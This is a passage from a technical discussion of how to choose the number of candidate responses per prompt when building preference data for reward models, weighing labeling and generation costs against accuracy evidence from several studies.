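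The middle-band result may fit the prediction, depending on where the test responses fall. Making that band rarer reduces the probability mass between the 10th and 50th percentiles from 40% to 37%, but increases the mass between the 10th and 35th from 25% to 33%. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell when responses in the middle and upper bands were made more common and rose when they were made rarer. Pukdee and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback score distributions as weaker evidence for their explanation.

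### Choosing N

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when they are plentiful. In the UltraFeedback comparison, N = 16 needed a quarter as many pairs as N = 2 but twice as many generated responses (32,768 against 16,384). The larger N therefore saves labeling effort only if picking the best of 16 responses takes less work than picking the better of two responses four times. That is realistic for images, which people can compare at a glance, but doubtful for long answers.

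The paper's estimate of the labeling required is too low. It puts the number of pairwise comparisons in a tournament among N candidates at about $\log_2 N$, but that is the number of rounds. Every candidate except the winner has to lose once, so the tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. For 2,048 sets of 16 candidates, that makes 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the N = 2 dataset. If the judge compares two responses at a time, N = 16 requires both more labels and more generation than N = 2.

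A developer who already has a label for the best of 16 responses can pair that winner with each of the other 15. Averaging the loss over these pairs gives the same expected loss as pairing the winner with one randomly chosen loser, with less sampling noise and no extra labels. This does not fix poor connectivity, because the losers are still never compared with each other.

Preference optimization experiments also suggest that N should not be raised without limit. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. With best-vs-worst pairs, the trained language model stopped improving or got worse. It kept improving when the best of all the samples was paired with the worst of only five, so the choice of the rejected response seems to have caused the problem. In a smaller test in *DCRM*, raising N from 5 to 8 for Llama-2-7B-Chat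 increased one benchmark score from 22.4 to 23.4 and another from 17.2 to 17.9. Both studies measure the language model's output, so they do not show how accurately a reward model would rank responses.

For most text datasets with an automated judge, a small N with more pairs is the sensible starting point. A larger N is worth trying when the number of pairs is fixed and small. Different values of N should be compared at the same total budget, and the reward model should be tested on its intended use. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which trained linear heads on frozen vision-language models, found that higher accuracy on pairs does not always mean better selection among N candidates. Retraining on checked outputs from the model that wrote the captions improved caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy.
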